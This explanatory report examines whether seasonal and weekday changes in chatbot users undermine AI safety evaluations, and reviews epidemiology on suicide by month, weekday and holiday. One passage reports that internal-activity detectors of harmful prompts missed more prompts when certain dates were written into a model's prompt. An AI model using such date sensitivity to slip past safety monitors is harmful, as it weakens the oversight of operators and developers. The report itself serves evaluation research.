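# Calendar-driven changes in AI users and requests, and whether safety evaluations miss them

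## What a safety evaluation measures, and how the calendar could change the result

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model gives harmful answers, and how often. Companies run these tests before they release a model, mostly on prompts written or selected in advance. After release, the prompts come from whoever is using the chatbot, and that changes with the time of day and the calendar, such as when schools close, when offices empty at weekends, or when some people lie awake at night. It is an open question whether these changes are large enough to make a safety result misleading. The mix of users may well change without changing any safety figure enough to matter.

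### What developers test before release

The AI company Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, a model it released in September 2026, are a fair example of the practice. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes two main ways of testing for harmful conversations. In a single-turn test, the model receives one message and writes one reply. These tests cover 16 policy areas and seven languages, and Anthropic measures the share of replies that do not help with the harm. In a multi-turn test, the conversation continues past the first reply. Anthropic's policy experts describe an imaginary user's persona, goal and tactics, another Claude model plays that user, and Anthropic grades the whole conversation against a rubric.

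A *static evaluation* is a safety test that uses a fixed set of prompts, so its result does not depend on when people use the model. The single-turn test fits this definition. The multi-turn test fits it less closely because the simulated user improvises, but its scenarios also come from a specification, not from that week's users. Fixed prompts are useful because if a new model and its predecessor answer the same questions, a difference in score comes from the models.

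A static evaluation can still consist of real conversations. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, takes some of its evaluation prompts from *production traffic*, the conversations people have with a released model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company built this set of prompts around cases its existing models were not yet handling well.

### Stress tests and forecasts

A developer may want to learn two things from a test. One is how the model behaves in a given hard situation, for example when a teenager hints at self-harm over several messages without saying so outright. The other is how often harm will occur once millions of people use the model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes both as intertwined goals of testing across the industry.

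A forecast requires a good idea of who will write to the model and about what, but a stress test requires no knowledge of the traffic. If a model encourages someone in a crisis to do something harmful, that is a fault on any date. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns against taking its stress tests for forecasts. It says that error rates on the challenging prompts "are not representative of average production traffic", and that the results for users under 18 do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in typical use.

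Failure rates in tests and in real use can differ widely. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where several of them work. On published test questions about suicide and self-harm, Ash failed in 0.4 to 11.27 percent of runs, depending on the test. In 20,000 real conversations, the team found three (0.015 percent) in which a user mentioned self-injury and no crisis intervention followed. Much of the difference is because most of the real conversations had nothing to do with suicide or self-harm. In addition, the test questions went to Ash's language model alone, while real users also had a separate detector that displays crisis resources. The failures were also of different kinds, since answering a dangerous question directly in a test is not the same as leaving out a helpline in a real conversation.

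Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about real use from a test. The test must have enough prompts to tell a real difference from chance, the prompts must represent those the model will receive (Kaur calls this "distributional validity"), and good behavior must extend beyond the particular prompts tested. Seasonal changes in users and requests threaten distributional validity, but a test can also fail to predict real use simply because it has too few prompts. By Kaur's calculation, 520 prompts without a failure are 0.77 times as likely if a model causes harm once in 1,000 prompts as if it does so once in 2,000, which is very weak evidence against the higher rate. If the two candidate rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 138 prompts without a failure are enough to halve the odds of the higher one. So when a small test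 misses a rare failure, sample size is the first explanation to consider, before the season.

### The request mix and the two failure rates

On a Tuesday morning in term time, a general-purpose chatbot might get homework questions from pupils, emails to rewrite from office workers, and error messages from programmers. On a Saturday night in the holidays, most of those users would be gone. The remaining users would ask about recipes, films and travel, and some would write about loneliness or fear. The model would be the same, but the *request mix*, meaning the share of production traffic from each kind of request or user group, would have changed.

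The term-time half of this picture is easy to document on a small scale. *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education* (2026) reports that a university study bot received 19 requests on 8 September 2024 and 92 on 26 September, the day of the first exam. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chatbot conversations, ChatGPT and its competitor Grok have similar activity curves over the day in users' local time, which suggests that the timing depends on users' routines rather than on the product. The Saturday-night half is still only a guess, especially for *users at risk*, meaning those whose messages show signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm, psychosis, mania or harmful dependence on the AI system.

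A *conditional failure rate* is how often a model responds unsafely to one kind of request, regardless of how common that kind is. The *overall failure rate* is how often it responds unsafely across all traffic, which is the average of the conditional rates weighted by each kind's share of traffic. For example, Ash's three failures made up 0.38 percent of the conversations that an automated judge had flagged as possibly involving suicide or self-injury. That implies about 790 flagged conversations, or 4 percent of the 20,000. A conditional rate of 0.38 percent on 4 percent of the traffic gives the overall rate of 0.015 percent. If the flagged share doubled one weekend while the conditional rate stayed the same, the overall rate would also double.

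The share of requests that come from people in distress can also grow without any more people being in distress. When homework questions disappear in July, every other kind of request makes up a larger share of the total, so the overall failure rate rises even though the number of unsafe replies stays the same. Anyone who reports a seasonal rise in a rate should therefore report the counts too.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to test a system and the data the system receives in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the research paper behind OpenAI's announcement, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues list seasonal variation as one cause of distribution shift, along with new applications, newly connected tools, privacy changes and world events. They advise reading any forecast as conditional on the traffic used to produce it.

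### Three ways the calendar could matter

The simplest possibility is that the number of at-risk users rises or falls at certain times, which changes the mix of requests but not how often the model fails on each kind of request. A stress test would then be as good as before, and only the forecast of how often harm occurs would be wrong.

A category may also keep its size while the people in it, or the way they write, change. The conditional failure rate could then change too, and an evaluator who only counts conversations per category would miss it. Results for Fable 5.1 suggest how much failure rates can vary within one category. On single messages about suicide and self-harm, the model gave a harmless reply 99.3 percent of the time. In multi-turn conversations, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60 percent of cases (give or take 14 points). Both figures are for the model without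 a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before every chat. With the system prompt used on Anthropic's consumer site, claude.ai, the multi-turn figure was 94 percent. The two kinds of test are graded differently, so conversation length does not explain the whole drop. Still, if people in distress asked one question on a Tuesday but talked for two hours on a Saturday night, the single-turn score would poorly predict how the model behaves on Saturday. Checking whether they do this requires traffic data.

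Finally, the model may answer differently because its prompt contains the date. Many open models come with a chat template, a piece of code that formats each request and often writes today's date into the system prompt, where the user does not see it. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only this date for six models on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and coding. Between two dates in the years 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6 percent of the test items switched between right and wrong. The total score moved by a median of only 2.3 percentage points, because most of the switches cancelled out. Moving the date by one day flipped 4.3 percent of items, about as many as changing how many prompts the computer processes at once. None of the eleven evaluation tools they checked fixes the date by default, so a test whose questions never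 change can still send the model a slightly different prompt every day.

This shows sensitivity to the date, which is a weaker finding than a seasonal pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) looked for such a pattern in *Dating the Model* by running nine models under the dates of a whole year. A model's accuracy on its best and worst dates differed by up to 6 percent on multiple-choice questions and 14 percent on mathematics, but no date or season was consistently better. The median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02. A given date shifted two models' accuracy in the same direction 51 percent of the time, about as often as expected by chance. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 also varied, by up to 4 percent within one week of December 2025.

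A correlation of that kind would miss a peak in the middle of winter. The comparison between models would catch a peak they all shared, but one model could still have its own seasonal pattern, and Zahran and colleagues found a hint of this. January dates changed the output of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, five times as much as its median date did. Detectors that read the model's internal activity missed 3.7 to 4.4 percent of harmful prompts under dates in mid-December 2024 and mid-January, instead of 2.4 percent. However, the researchers had picked those dates because they affected the model most, and in two of the other models the year mattered more than the month. No plausible date made a statistically significant difference to how often any of the six models refused harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

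Neither team tested conversations with people in distress, so the question remains open. For now, the date looks much more like a source of noise than a seasonal hazard, and evaluators should hold it constant and record it. Even naming the season outright has a modest effect, including on travel answers, where season should matter. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a model's travel answers differed between summer and winter by 0.098 on a measure of divergence, compared with 0.33 when the imagined traveler's age changed.

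### What is not a calendar effect

A *calendar effect* is a change that recurs with the hour, weekday, holiday, school term or season. Lasting trends and one-off events can look like calendar effects in a short stretch of data.

Growth in the number of users is the most common of these. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures as the failure rate times the number of queries. If a service's traffic doubles between June and December and its failure rate stays the same, its expected number of failures also doubles.

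The topics people ask about also drift over time. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) describes use broadening towards personal and reflective conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the range of topics per user grew steadily, with a marked rise after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and that use for health and mental health also grew. Someone who compared one spring with the following winter could mistake this drift, or the effect of the launch, for a seasonal change. They could make the same mistake with a news event, such as a disaster or scandal, that dominates a week of requests and never recurs.

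Companies also change their products without announcing it. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports results from questioning Anthropic's Sonnet 5 every day. On six days in September, the model gave a different training cutoff date, wrote comments about 16 percent longer and gave proposed reforms lower scores. Apparently, another model or configuration was running under the same name. Four of the six days ran from a Friday to a Monday, so an analyst with only that week's data might have mistaken the change for a weekend effect.

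The analyst's method can also change between seasons. Stamatis and colleagues drew half of their conversations from September 2025 and half from December. In September, clinicians reviewed a conversation that the detector had missed if the automated judge flagged it in one of four runs, but in December only if the judge flagged it in three. A seasonal comparison could therefore show fewer failures in December because of the stricter rule alone.

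Repeating the comparison over several years helps protect against all of these. One December that differs from November is a single observation, but if several Decembers differ in the same direction, after allowing for growth and launches, the calendar becomes a plausible explanation.

### The order of work

The first step is to find out when people are at risk. An evaluator should check death records and crisis contacts before building a test around the popular belief that suicides peak in December. The usual measure is *relative risk*, the rate on one kind of day divided by the rate on a reference day, so 1.10 means 10 percent higher. The next step is to check chatbot traffic, because a rise in distress that never reaches a chatbot cannot change the chatbot's failure rate. The evaluator can then use both sets of data to calculate how much a safety figure would change, which may be very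 little.

A sensible next step is to check what existing evaluations hold fixed, and to test whether a forecast from one season is accurate in another. OpenAI's *deployment simulation* offers a way to do this. An unreleased model continues real conversations recorded from an earlier model, starting each from a *conversation prefix*, the part up to a user's message. Redesigning the evaluations comes last, because it takes money and effort that only a large enough calendar effect would justify.

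## Suicide deaths by month: the December low and the spring and summer high

*What's Behind the Holiday-Suicide Myth* (2023), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that December never had the highest daily suicide rate in the previous 20 years, and that April, June, August and October typically had higher rates. The center also asked 1,657 US adults which of these five months has the most suicides, and 81 percent chose December. An evaluator who shares this belief might start a seasonal test with Christmas.

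### The December low in the United States

In 2024, December had the fewest suicides per day of any month in the US, and November had the second fewest. August had the most, followed by July. These figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Lowest Suicide Rate Is in December* (2025), which uses provisional counts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. December also had the fewest suicides per day in 2023, according to the center's *Suicide Rate Is Low During the Holidays, but the Holiday-Suicide Myth Persists*, and in 2021, according to its *The Undying Holiday Suicide Myth*. In the table, rank 1 is the month with the most suicides per day.

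| Year | Highest month | January | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | August | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| 2022 | June | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| 2023 | August | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| 2024 | August | 9 | 11 | 12 |

Only December has the same rank every year. January ranked fifth in 2023, so the low doesn't always last all winter. The timing of the high is also less settled. In *Suicide timing in 18 states of the United States from 2003-2014*, Tian, Zack and colleagues found a rise from March to a peak in September.

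Ranking the months also doesn't show how much they differ, and the differences are fairly small. *Seasonality of Mass Shooting Events and Deaths by Suicide* (2026) covers 360,827 US suicides and adjusts for month length. Deaths were 8.7 percent below average in December, 3.9 percent below in January and 3.7 percent below in February. They were 4.3 percent above average in June, 4.2 percent above in July and 5.7 percent above in August. The relative risk for August compared with December is therefore about 1.16.

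### Why the belief persists

The Annenberg center has tracked newspaper coverage since the winter of 1999–2000. Each year, its researchers search two news databases for stories from mid-November to the end of January that link suicide with the holidays, and sort them into those that support the false belief that suicides rise then and those that debunk it. For 2024–25 they found 19 supporting stories and 82 debunking ones, but 80 of the 82 were reprints of a single column, so only three separate pieces debunked the belief. The winter before, 15 stories supported it and 11 debunked it. Debunking stories have outnumbered supporting ones in only 10 of 26 seasons.

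Some of the mistaken stories quoted people readers would expect to know, including police and a sheriff's office. Academic writing can mislead too. *A systematic review of the association between climate change and suicidality* (2026) states that suicide rates peak in December, but the same paragraph puts the highest rates in spring and early summer. The study it cites for December appears to have measured suicidal thoughts, not deaths.

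The error can do harm. US guidelines for reporting on suicide advise journalists not to publicize seasonal increases, especially unfounded ones, because such stories may influence people already in crisis. The same caution makes sense for AI companies that publish seasonal safety results.

### The pattern in other countries

Researchers have described a spring rise and a winter fall in suicides since the 19th century. In *Seasonality of suicide*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) analyzed 1.1 million suicides in 354 communities in 12 countries between 1986 and 2016. They fitted a smooth yearly curve to each community's weekly counts and combined the curves by country. In the northern hemisphere, the curves generally peaked in April or May and were lowest in December or January, but Romania's peaked in July. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Mexico and Switzerland had a second rise in autumn.

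The team measured the size of the pattern by dividing the rate in the highest week by the rate in the lowest. This peak-to-trough ratio ranged from 1.05 to 1.47. It was highest in Romania (1.47) and South Korea (1.45), and below 1.2 in Switzerland, the UK and the US.

Kaufman and Fitzmaurice (2021), in *Temporal patterns of suicide and circulatory system disease-related mortality are inversely correlated*, used national death registers from five countries and a simpler model. Leaving out the long-term trend and the correction for month length, the expected number of deaths *M* in month *t* is

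log *M* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ sin(2π*t*/12) + *b*₂ cos(2π*t*/12).

The model has a single wave per year, with a peak-to-trough ratio of exp(2√(*b*₁² + *b*₂²)). The low always falls six months after the high, so a July peak in the US puts the modeled low in January, even though December has the fewest deaths.

In the southern hemisphere the pattern reverses, though less clearly in Brazil. Kaufman and Fitzmaurice estimated a December high and a June low for both Australia and Brazil. Dan Romer, the Annenberg center's research director, also found Australia's lowest daily rate in June, with the highest in January and February. But for Brazil, Yu and colleagues, whose curves could have two peaks, found highs in April and October and a low in January, just a month after Kaufman and Fitzmaurice's high.

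Some of the largest swings are in eastern and southeastern Europe. *Variations in suicide method and in suicide occurrence by season* reports that 10.4 percent of Russia's suicides between 2002 and 2012 occurred in May and 6.4 percent in December. Croatia averaged 73 suicides in May and 51 in December, according to *An Exploratory Analysis of Fifteen Years Suicide Trends Using Population-Level Data*.

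Croatia's February average was even lower, at 50, but February is about a tenth shorter than December. *Seasonal variations in suicide mortality in Canada* (Lau, Plouffe and colleagues, 2026) reports a July peak of 0.95 deaths per 100,000 people and a February low of 0.78, a ratio of 1.22. It describes no correction for month length. Dividing its monthly rates by the number of days in each month moves Canada's low to December and its high to June. The peak-to-low ratio barely changes, to 1.23.

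| Country and years | High | Low | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2002–2012 | May | December | 1.6 | *Variations in suicide method and in suicide occurrence by season* |
| Croatia, 2004–2018 | May–June | December | 1.4 | *An Exploratory Analysis of Fifteen Years Suicide Trends Using Population-Level Data*, per day |
| South Korea, 2010–2018 | June | December | 1.27 | Kaufman and Fitzmaurice |
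| Canada without Québec, 2001–2015 | June | December | 1.23 | Lau and colleagues, per day |
| United States, 2014–2020 | August | December | 1.16 | *Seasonality of Mass Shooting Events and Deaths by Suicide* |
| Australia, 2009–2017 | December | June | 1.14 | Kaufman and Fitzmaurice |
| Brazil, 2010–2018 | December | June | 1.12 | Kaufman and Fitzmaurice |
| England and Wales, 2010–2015 | April | October | 1.08 | Kaufman and Fitzmaurice |

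Small differences between these ratios mean little because the methods differ. South Korea's ratio, for example, is 1.27 in one study and 1.45 in another. Chance also inflates the ratios, especially when there are few deaths. Monthly counts vary even without a seasonal pattern, so the ratio of the highest month to the lowest is almost always above 1.

### Sex, age, latitude and change over time

Suicide rates tend to vary more by season among older people. Yu and colleagues found this in six countries, including Japan, Canada and the US. *Suicide among older adults in Ireland* (2026) reports that the rate was 38 percent higher in summer than in winter among people aged 60 and over, but only 11 percent higher among those aged 18 to 59. In Canada the ratio was highest for people over 65, at 1.41, but there were so few deaths that the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.85 to 2.33. If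 a chatbot's users are younger than the general population, national death figures probably overstate the seasonal change among them. Young people's deaths may also follow the school year.

Evidence is mixed on whether the seasonal pattern is stronger in men or women. In the UK and the US, Yu and colleagues found a larger swing among women. In Canada, the ratios for men and women were similar, but only the men's pattern was stable from year to year. In Ireland, the pattern was also clearer among men.

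Within some regions, suicides seem to vary more by season farther from the equator. *Accentuation of suicides but not homicides with rising latitudes of Greenland* reports that suicides are more concentrated in the sunny months at higher latitudes, and cites a study that found no seasonal variation in Singapore, which is almost on the equator. Yu and colleagues also found larger seasonal swings in colder communities. But latitude doesn't reliably predict differences between countries. *Seasonality of Suicidal Behavior*, a review, describes a comparison of 28 nations in which the average spring rate was 1.70 times the winter rate in Portugal and only 1.08 times in Canada.

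Some researchers have predicted that the pattern will disappear as more people live in cities, where the seasons affect work and social life less. Most long-run studies find that the pattern has weakened, according to *Suicide in Hungary*, but others find no change or a strengthening. Yu and colleagues compared the years before and after 2000 in eight countries and found that the spring peak had shrunk in Canada but grown in Spain, Taiwan and the UK. An evaluator should therefore use recent figures for the country in question rather than assume that an old pattern has survived or faded.

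### The January peak in Britain

British studies fit the general picture least well. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Association of holidays and the day of the week with suicide risk*, write that earlier UK research found a peak in January, which seems to contradict the spring peak elsewhere. They cite two studies. Cavanagh, Ibrahim and colleagues, in *The timing of general population and patient suicide in England, 1997-2012*, reported higher risk early in the year and lower risk around Christmas. Page, Hajat and Kovats, in *Relationship Between Daily Suicide Counts and Temperature in England and Wales*, found no spring or summer peak between 1993 and 2003. But Lau and colleagues cite the Cavanagh study as evidence for a spring peak.

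Other British data show a spring or summer high. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* describes peaks in both seasons in monthly counts for 2010 to 2014, and Kaufman and Fitzmaurice put the high in April. The UK government's *Near to real-time suspected suicide surveillance (nRTSSS) for England* (2026) shows both a January high and a summer high. Between April 2024 and April 2026, the highest monthly rate was in July 2025, at 12.6 per 100,000 people, followed by January 2025 at 12.1 and June 2025 at 12.0. January 2026 was not among the top three. These are provisional police figures, and the share of the population they cover varies by month.

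The disagreement most likely arises because the seasonal effect in Britain is small compared with random variation. Kaufman and Fitzmaurice's data contain about 406 suicides a month in England and Wales. Chance alone would typically move a count of that size by about 5 percent, while a peak-to-trough ratio of 1.08 means the season moves it by only 4 percent in either direction, so almost any month could have the highest count in a single year. The US has roughly 3,600 suicides a month in the same data, so chance moves the count by less than 2 percent and the seasonal pattern is much easier to see. Chance is a weaker explanation for Cavanagh and colleagues' result, which covers 16 years. Part of their early-year excess may come from New Year's Day.

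### Daylight, temperature and social activity

Nobody has established why suicides rise in spring and summer. One proposed cause is daylight, which affects levels of serotonin, a chemical messenger involved in regulating emotion. The rapid change in daylight in spring might therefore affect people who are already vulnerable. The reversal in the southern hemisphere and the results from Greenland and Singapore fit this idea. However, suicides vary much more over the year in South Korea than in England, which doesn't fit because day length changes far more in England.

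The evidence for temperature is more direct. Page and colleagues found that when the daily mean in England and Wales was above 18°C, each additional degree was associated with 3.8 percent more suicides. PsychiatryOnline reports that the analysis adjusted for month and hours of daylight, so the association was not just a result of summer being both warm and bright. But suicides rose by more than 40 percent during the 1995 heatwave and did not change during the 2003 one. The same data had no summer peak, so a real effect of hot days may not produce a visible seasonal pattern in a cool country.

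Sim's *Nonlinear temperature suicide association in Japan* found that suicide risk rose with temperature up to 24.4°C and then leveled off. That would put the highest risk in the warm months, but Yu and colleagues found Japan's main peak in spring.

Kaufman and Fitzmaurice suggest that heat and light could act together by increasing the body's production of nitric oxide, a gas that relaxes blood vessels. Studies have found high levels of it in people who have attempted suicide. In four of the five countries the researchers studied, suicides were high when deaths from circulatory disease were low, as this theory would predict. But many things change between winter and summer, and Kaufman and Fitzmaurice call the role of nitric oxide speculative.

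The third explanation is social. Work and social contact pick up in spring and bring more stress and conflict. A related theory, the "broken promise effect", holds that people in despair may wait for a fresh start and be at greater risk when it disappoints them. Yu and colleagues found larger seasonal swings in communities with more elderly residents. These communities are often rural, where work depends more on the season, but older people's greater sensitivity to temperature could also explain the finding.

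The US figures for December also suggest that weather is not the only cause. January is usually colder, but suicides in January were only 3.9 percent below average, compared with 8.7 percent in December. The holidays may lower the December rate because people have more company or put off a decision until the new year. Romer thinks the low rate is mostly due to winter. Australia celebrates the same holidays in summer and has no December low, which supports that view. Winter could account for most of the dip and the holidays for some of it.

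Yu and colleagues propose separating these causes by removing the effects of temperature and sunshine from the data and checking whether any seasonal pattern remains. They knew of no study that had done this.

### Using death records to plan a test

In most northern countries, an evaluator can expect the fewest suicides in or near December and the most between April and August. The difference is about 15 percent in the US, 20 to 25 percent in Canada, and larger in South Korea and parts of eastern Europe. For England and Wales, it is reasonable to start by assuming a difference of less than 10 percent, but the highest month is uncertain. In Australia, the low is probably in June.

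If conversations about suicide averaged 1 percent of a chatbot's US traffic and rose and fell exactly as suicide deaths do, their share would be about 0.91 percent in December and 1.06 percent in August, assuming all other traffic stayed constant. The share would vary less in worldwide traffic, because the southern summer would offset part of the northern winter. But these conversations may not follow deaths at all. Romer accepts that many people feel sad around the holidays, and they may well write to a chatbot about it in December, when fewer people die by suicide.

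On this evidence, adding safeguards only for December would therefore be a mistake. In the US, they would cover the month with the fewest deaths and end before the spring rise. In Australia, they would end while the rate was still near its highest. Moving them to August would be little better, because even in December the US has more than 90% of its average daily number of suicides.

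## Suicide deaths by day: Mondays, weekends, Christmas and New Year's Day

A monthly figure can hide single days on which many more or many fewer people die by suicide. In an October 2024 study in the medical journal *The BMJ*, Lee and colleagues looked for such days among 1,701,286 suicides in 740 locations in 26 countries and territories between 1971 and 2019. In every country, suicide risk was higher on Monday than on any other weekday, and in almost every country it rose on New Year's Day. At weekends and on Christmas Day, it rose in some countries and fell in others.

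### Separating a day from its season

Raw counts can't show whether a particular day matters. Christmas Day always falls in the northern winter, when suicides are less common anyway, and New Year's Day is sometimes also a Monday. Lee and colleagues therefore fitted a model to each country's daily counts that estimates these influences together. In simplified form, the expected number of suicides *M* on day *t* is

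log *M*(*t*) = *a* + weekday(*t*) + holiday(*t*) + season(*t*) + temperature(*t*).

The weekday part has one number for each day except Wednesday, the reference day. If Monday's number is 0.10, Monday's relative risk is exp(0.10), or about 1.11. The holiday part covers Christmas Day, New Year's Day and all other national holidays. Each of these has five numbers, one for each day from two days before to two days after. The temperature part uses the temperature on the day itself and the two days before.

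The season part is a smooth curve with four degrees of freedom per year, so it can change direction only every few months. It can follow a spring rise, but not a weekly rhythm or a jump on a single day. A Monday and the Wednesday after it have almost the same seasonal value, so any regular difference between them ends up in the weekday part. Similarly, the model compares New Year's Day with what the curve predicts for early January, not with the average for the year.

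The team then pooled the 26 sets of results. They allowed the effects to differ by region and re-estimated each country's effects from its own data and the pattern elsewhere. This makes the estimates for countries with few deaths more stable, but those estimates partly reflect data from other countries. Guatemala contributed 145 suicides over ten years. At that rate, the expected total for all ten New Year's Days combined is less than one death, so Guatemala's own data provide almost no information about that day.

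The model also uses the same Monday effect all year, which may be wrong in some places. *Seasonal Differences in the Day-of-the-Week Pattern of Suicide in Queensland, Australia* reports about 80 Monday suicides per season among men in Greater Brisbane, but 107 in summer. The extra Monday deaths accounted for most of the summer rise. The finding covers one group in one city, and counts of that size vary a good deal by chance, so it needs repeating elsewhere.

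### Mondays and weekends

The table gives the lowest and highest country estimates from Lee and colleagues, with 95 percent confidence intervals. Mondays are compared with Wednesdays, and holidays with days that are not near a holiday.

| Day | Lowest relative risk | Highest relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Costa Rica, 1.02 (0.95–1.10) | Chile, 1.17 (1.09–1.25) |
| Christmas Day | Switzerland, 0.54 (0.39–0.76) | South Africa, 1.89 (1.01–3.56) |
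| New Year's Day | Japan, 0.93 (0.75–1.14) | Chile, 1.93 (1.31–2.85) |
| Other national holidays | United Kingdom, 0.80 (0.71–0.89) | Chile, 1.14 (0.97–1.35) |

The Monday effect is consistent but small. Mondays accounted for roughly 15 to 18 percent of suicides, compared with 14.3 percent if deaths were spread evenly over the week. *Suicide Risk over the Course of the Day, Week, and Life* (Plöderl, 2021) reports an average of 5.15 suicides on Mondays and 4.59 on Wednesdays in Austria between 1970 and 2017, a relative risk of 1.12, or about one extra death every two weeks nationwide. The same data showed no difference between full and new moons (relative risk 1.01, with an interval of 0.98 to 1.04), although many people, including clinicians, believe there is one.

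Saturdays and Sundays had the lowest risk in many countries in North America, Europe and Asia. In Austria, the relative risk was 0.88 on Saturdays and 0.92 on Sundays. But in South and Central America, South Africa and Finland, the risk was generally higher at weekends than on weekdays. In Russia, which Lee and colleagues did not include, suicides are spread almost evenly across the week. *Variations in suicide method and in suicide occurrence by season* reports that 14.9 percent of Russian suicides occurred on Mondays, 14.6 percent on Sundays and 13.8 percent on Fridays, the day with the lowest share.

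Suicides among younger people often don't follow the usual weekly pattern. Zollner, Moller and Jensen (2003), in *The relationship between suicide and day of the week, major holidays*, analyzed 35,680 suicides in Denmark. Across all ages, suicides were 15.8 percent above the expected number on Mondays and 11.7 percent below it on Saturdays, but among people aged 15 to 24 they peaked on Sundays. In Austria and Switzerland, Ajdacic-Gross, Tran and colleagues, in *Understanding weekly cycles in suicide*, found no Sunday dip among people under 30. If many of a chatbot's users are young, suicide risk among its users may therefore not fall on Sundays, even in a country where total suicides do.

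Suicides seem to peak on the first day of the working week rather than on Monday itself. In Israel, where the working week starts on Sunday, Weinberg and Lubin's *Elevated Suicide Rates on the First Workday* studied soldiers between 1974 and 2001. The suicide rate among young men was 60 percent higher on the first workday, but there was no such rise among women. Soldiers are an unusual group, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other people.

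Evaluators can prevent weekly patterns from biasing an average by sampling conversations from whole weeks, which include Mondays and Sundays in their normal proportions. Weekly patterns can still bias a sample taken only on weekdays, or a comparison between a Monday and a Saturday.

### Christmas and New Year's Day

The differences between days are much larger around the turn of the year. *Suicide risk on Christmas Eve, Christmas Day, New Year's Day* (Yeh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) combined earlier studies and compared each holiday with an average day of the year. Suicide deaths were 17 percent lower on Christmas Day (relative risk 0.83, interval 0.72 to 0.96) and 33 percent higher on New Year's Day (relative risk 1.33, interval 1.06 to 1.65). Christmas Eve and Valentine's Day did not differ reliably from an average day. The team found signs that small studies distort the New Year's Day result,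 so the 33 percent is less certain than its interval suggests.

By contrast, Lee and colleagues found that, on average across their 26 countries, the risk rose marginally on Christmas Day and the two days after it, although it generally fell in North America and Europe. The results probably differ because of the choice of countries, since 24 of the 28 studies that Yeh and colleagues included came from Europe or North America. The few Latin American results in Yeh and colleagues' review resemble those of Lee and colleagues. For example, 0.66 percent of Colombia's annual suicides fell on Christmas Day, more than twice the 0.27 percent expected for one day.

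Suicide risk rises more consistently on New Year's Day, with exceptions. Lee and colleagues write that the risk increased in all countries, and BMJ Group repeated this in its press release. But Japan's estimate is below 1, and its interval includes no change. Yeh and colleagues found no increase in South Korea or Switzerland. The Lunar New Year may matter more in South Korea, Taiwan and China. Lee and colleagues checked all three and found a change only in South Korea, where the risk fell.

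Cavanagh and colleagues studied 73,591 suicides in England between 1997 and 2012, about 12.6 a day. According to the National Elf Service's summary of their results, *Mondays and New Year’s Day associated with peaks in suicide incidence*, suicides were lowest in December. Christmas Day had the lowest average of any date, at 9.2 deaths, and New Year's Day, a week later, had the highest, at 17.6.

New Year's Day can explain only a small part of the high English suicide rates early in the year, and the three days of Christmas only a small part of a low December total. New Year's Day added about five deaths to a month that would otherwise have about 390, an increase of 1.3 percent. From Christmas Eve to Boxing Day, the risk was 20 percent lower for men and 40 percent lower for women. Since men made up three quarters of the deaths, this amounts to nine or ten fewer deaths, or about 2.4 percent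 of a month's total.

The change can also last longer than one day. *Springtime Peaks and Christmas Troughs* (Hofstra, Elfeddali and colleagues, 2018) reports 42 percent fewer suicides per day in the Netherlands at Christmas than on other December days. Suicides returned to the usual December level on 27 December, rose on 1 January and stayed high for the first weeks of the year. In Denmark, the low period began in mid-December, and the high period lasted until about 14 January.

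Suicides may peak on different dates among people already in psychiatric care. Among 19,318 people in England who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services, the highest day was 21 May, with an average of 4.9 deaths, compared with about 3.3 on an ordinary day. With 366 dates to compare, chance could well produce one that high, so 21 May probably has no special meaning. Chance is very unlikely to explain the general population's peak on New Year's Day, because the numbers are much larger and researchers already had reason to look at that date.

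### The broken-promise explanation and its rivals

Researchers most often explain these patterns with the broken-promise effect, which Gabennesch proposed in 1988. As Zollner and colleagues describe it, a person in despair holds on until the weekend or holiday and, if it brings no relief, may feel more hopeless than if there had been nothing to look forward to. The theory predicts fewer suicides before and during a break and more afterwards. This roughly matches the pattern around weekends and Christmas in much of Europe.

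Studies of suicide attempts offer some support. Jessen, Jensen and colleagues (1999), in *Attempted suicide and major public holidays in Europe*, concluded that a significant number of attempts shift from before and during a major holiday to after it. The shift appeared only around the most important holidays, such as Christmas, Easter and Whitsun, which fits the idea that higher expectations lead to greater disappointment.

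Long weekends provide a better test, because they delay the return to work. If Monday's peak comes from disappointment with the weekend, it should move to Tuesday when Monday is a holiday. Ajdacic-Gross and colleagues tested this using data on about 127,000 suicides in Austria and Switzerland over four decades. On the Monday after Pentecost, deaths were 37 percent below the predicted level among Austrian women and about a quarter below it among Swiss men. The usual Monday excess mostly disappeared, and Tuesday showed no statistically significant rise. The researchers infer that many people who postpone suicide never go through with it.

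This is evidence against the broken-promise theory, and also against the idea that people dread going back to work, since Tuesday was the first workday of those weeks. It isn't decisive, because the Tuesday estimate for Austrian men after Easter was about 8 percent above average, which is compatible with either no change or a small rebound. Scientific American's *The Christmastime Suicide Myth* reports that a different Austrian study did find an increase after Easter.

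The simplest explanation for the low days is that people have more company. The sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in the 19th century that suicide is less common when people feel part of a group, and many people see more of their family and friends at weekends and at Christmas. This would explain a dip with no rebound afterwards. If the theory is right, suicides should also fall when an election brings a country together. In Denmark, Zollner and colleagues found fewer suicides on national election days but more on European Parliament election days, when fewer Danes vote.

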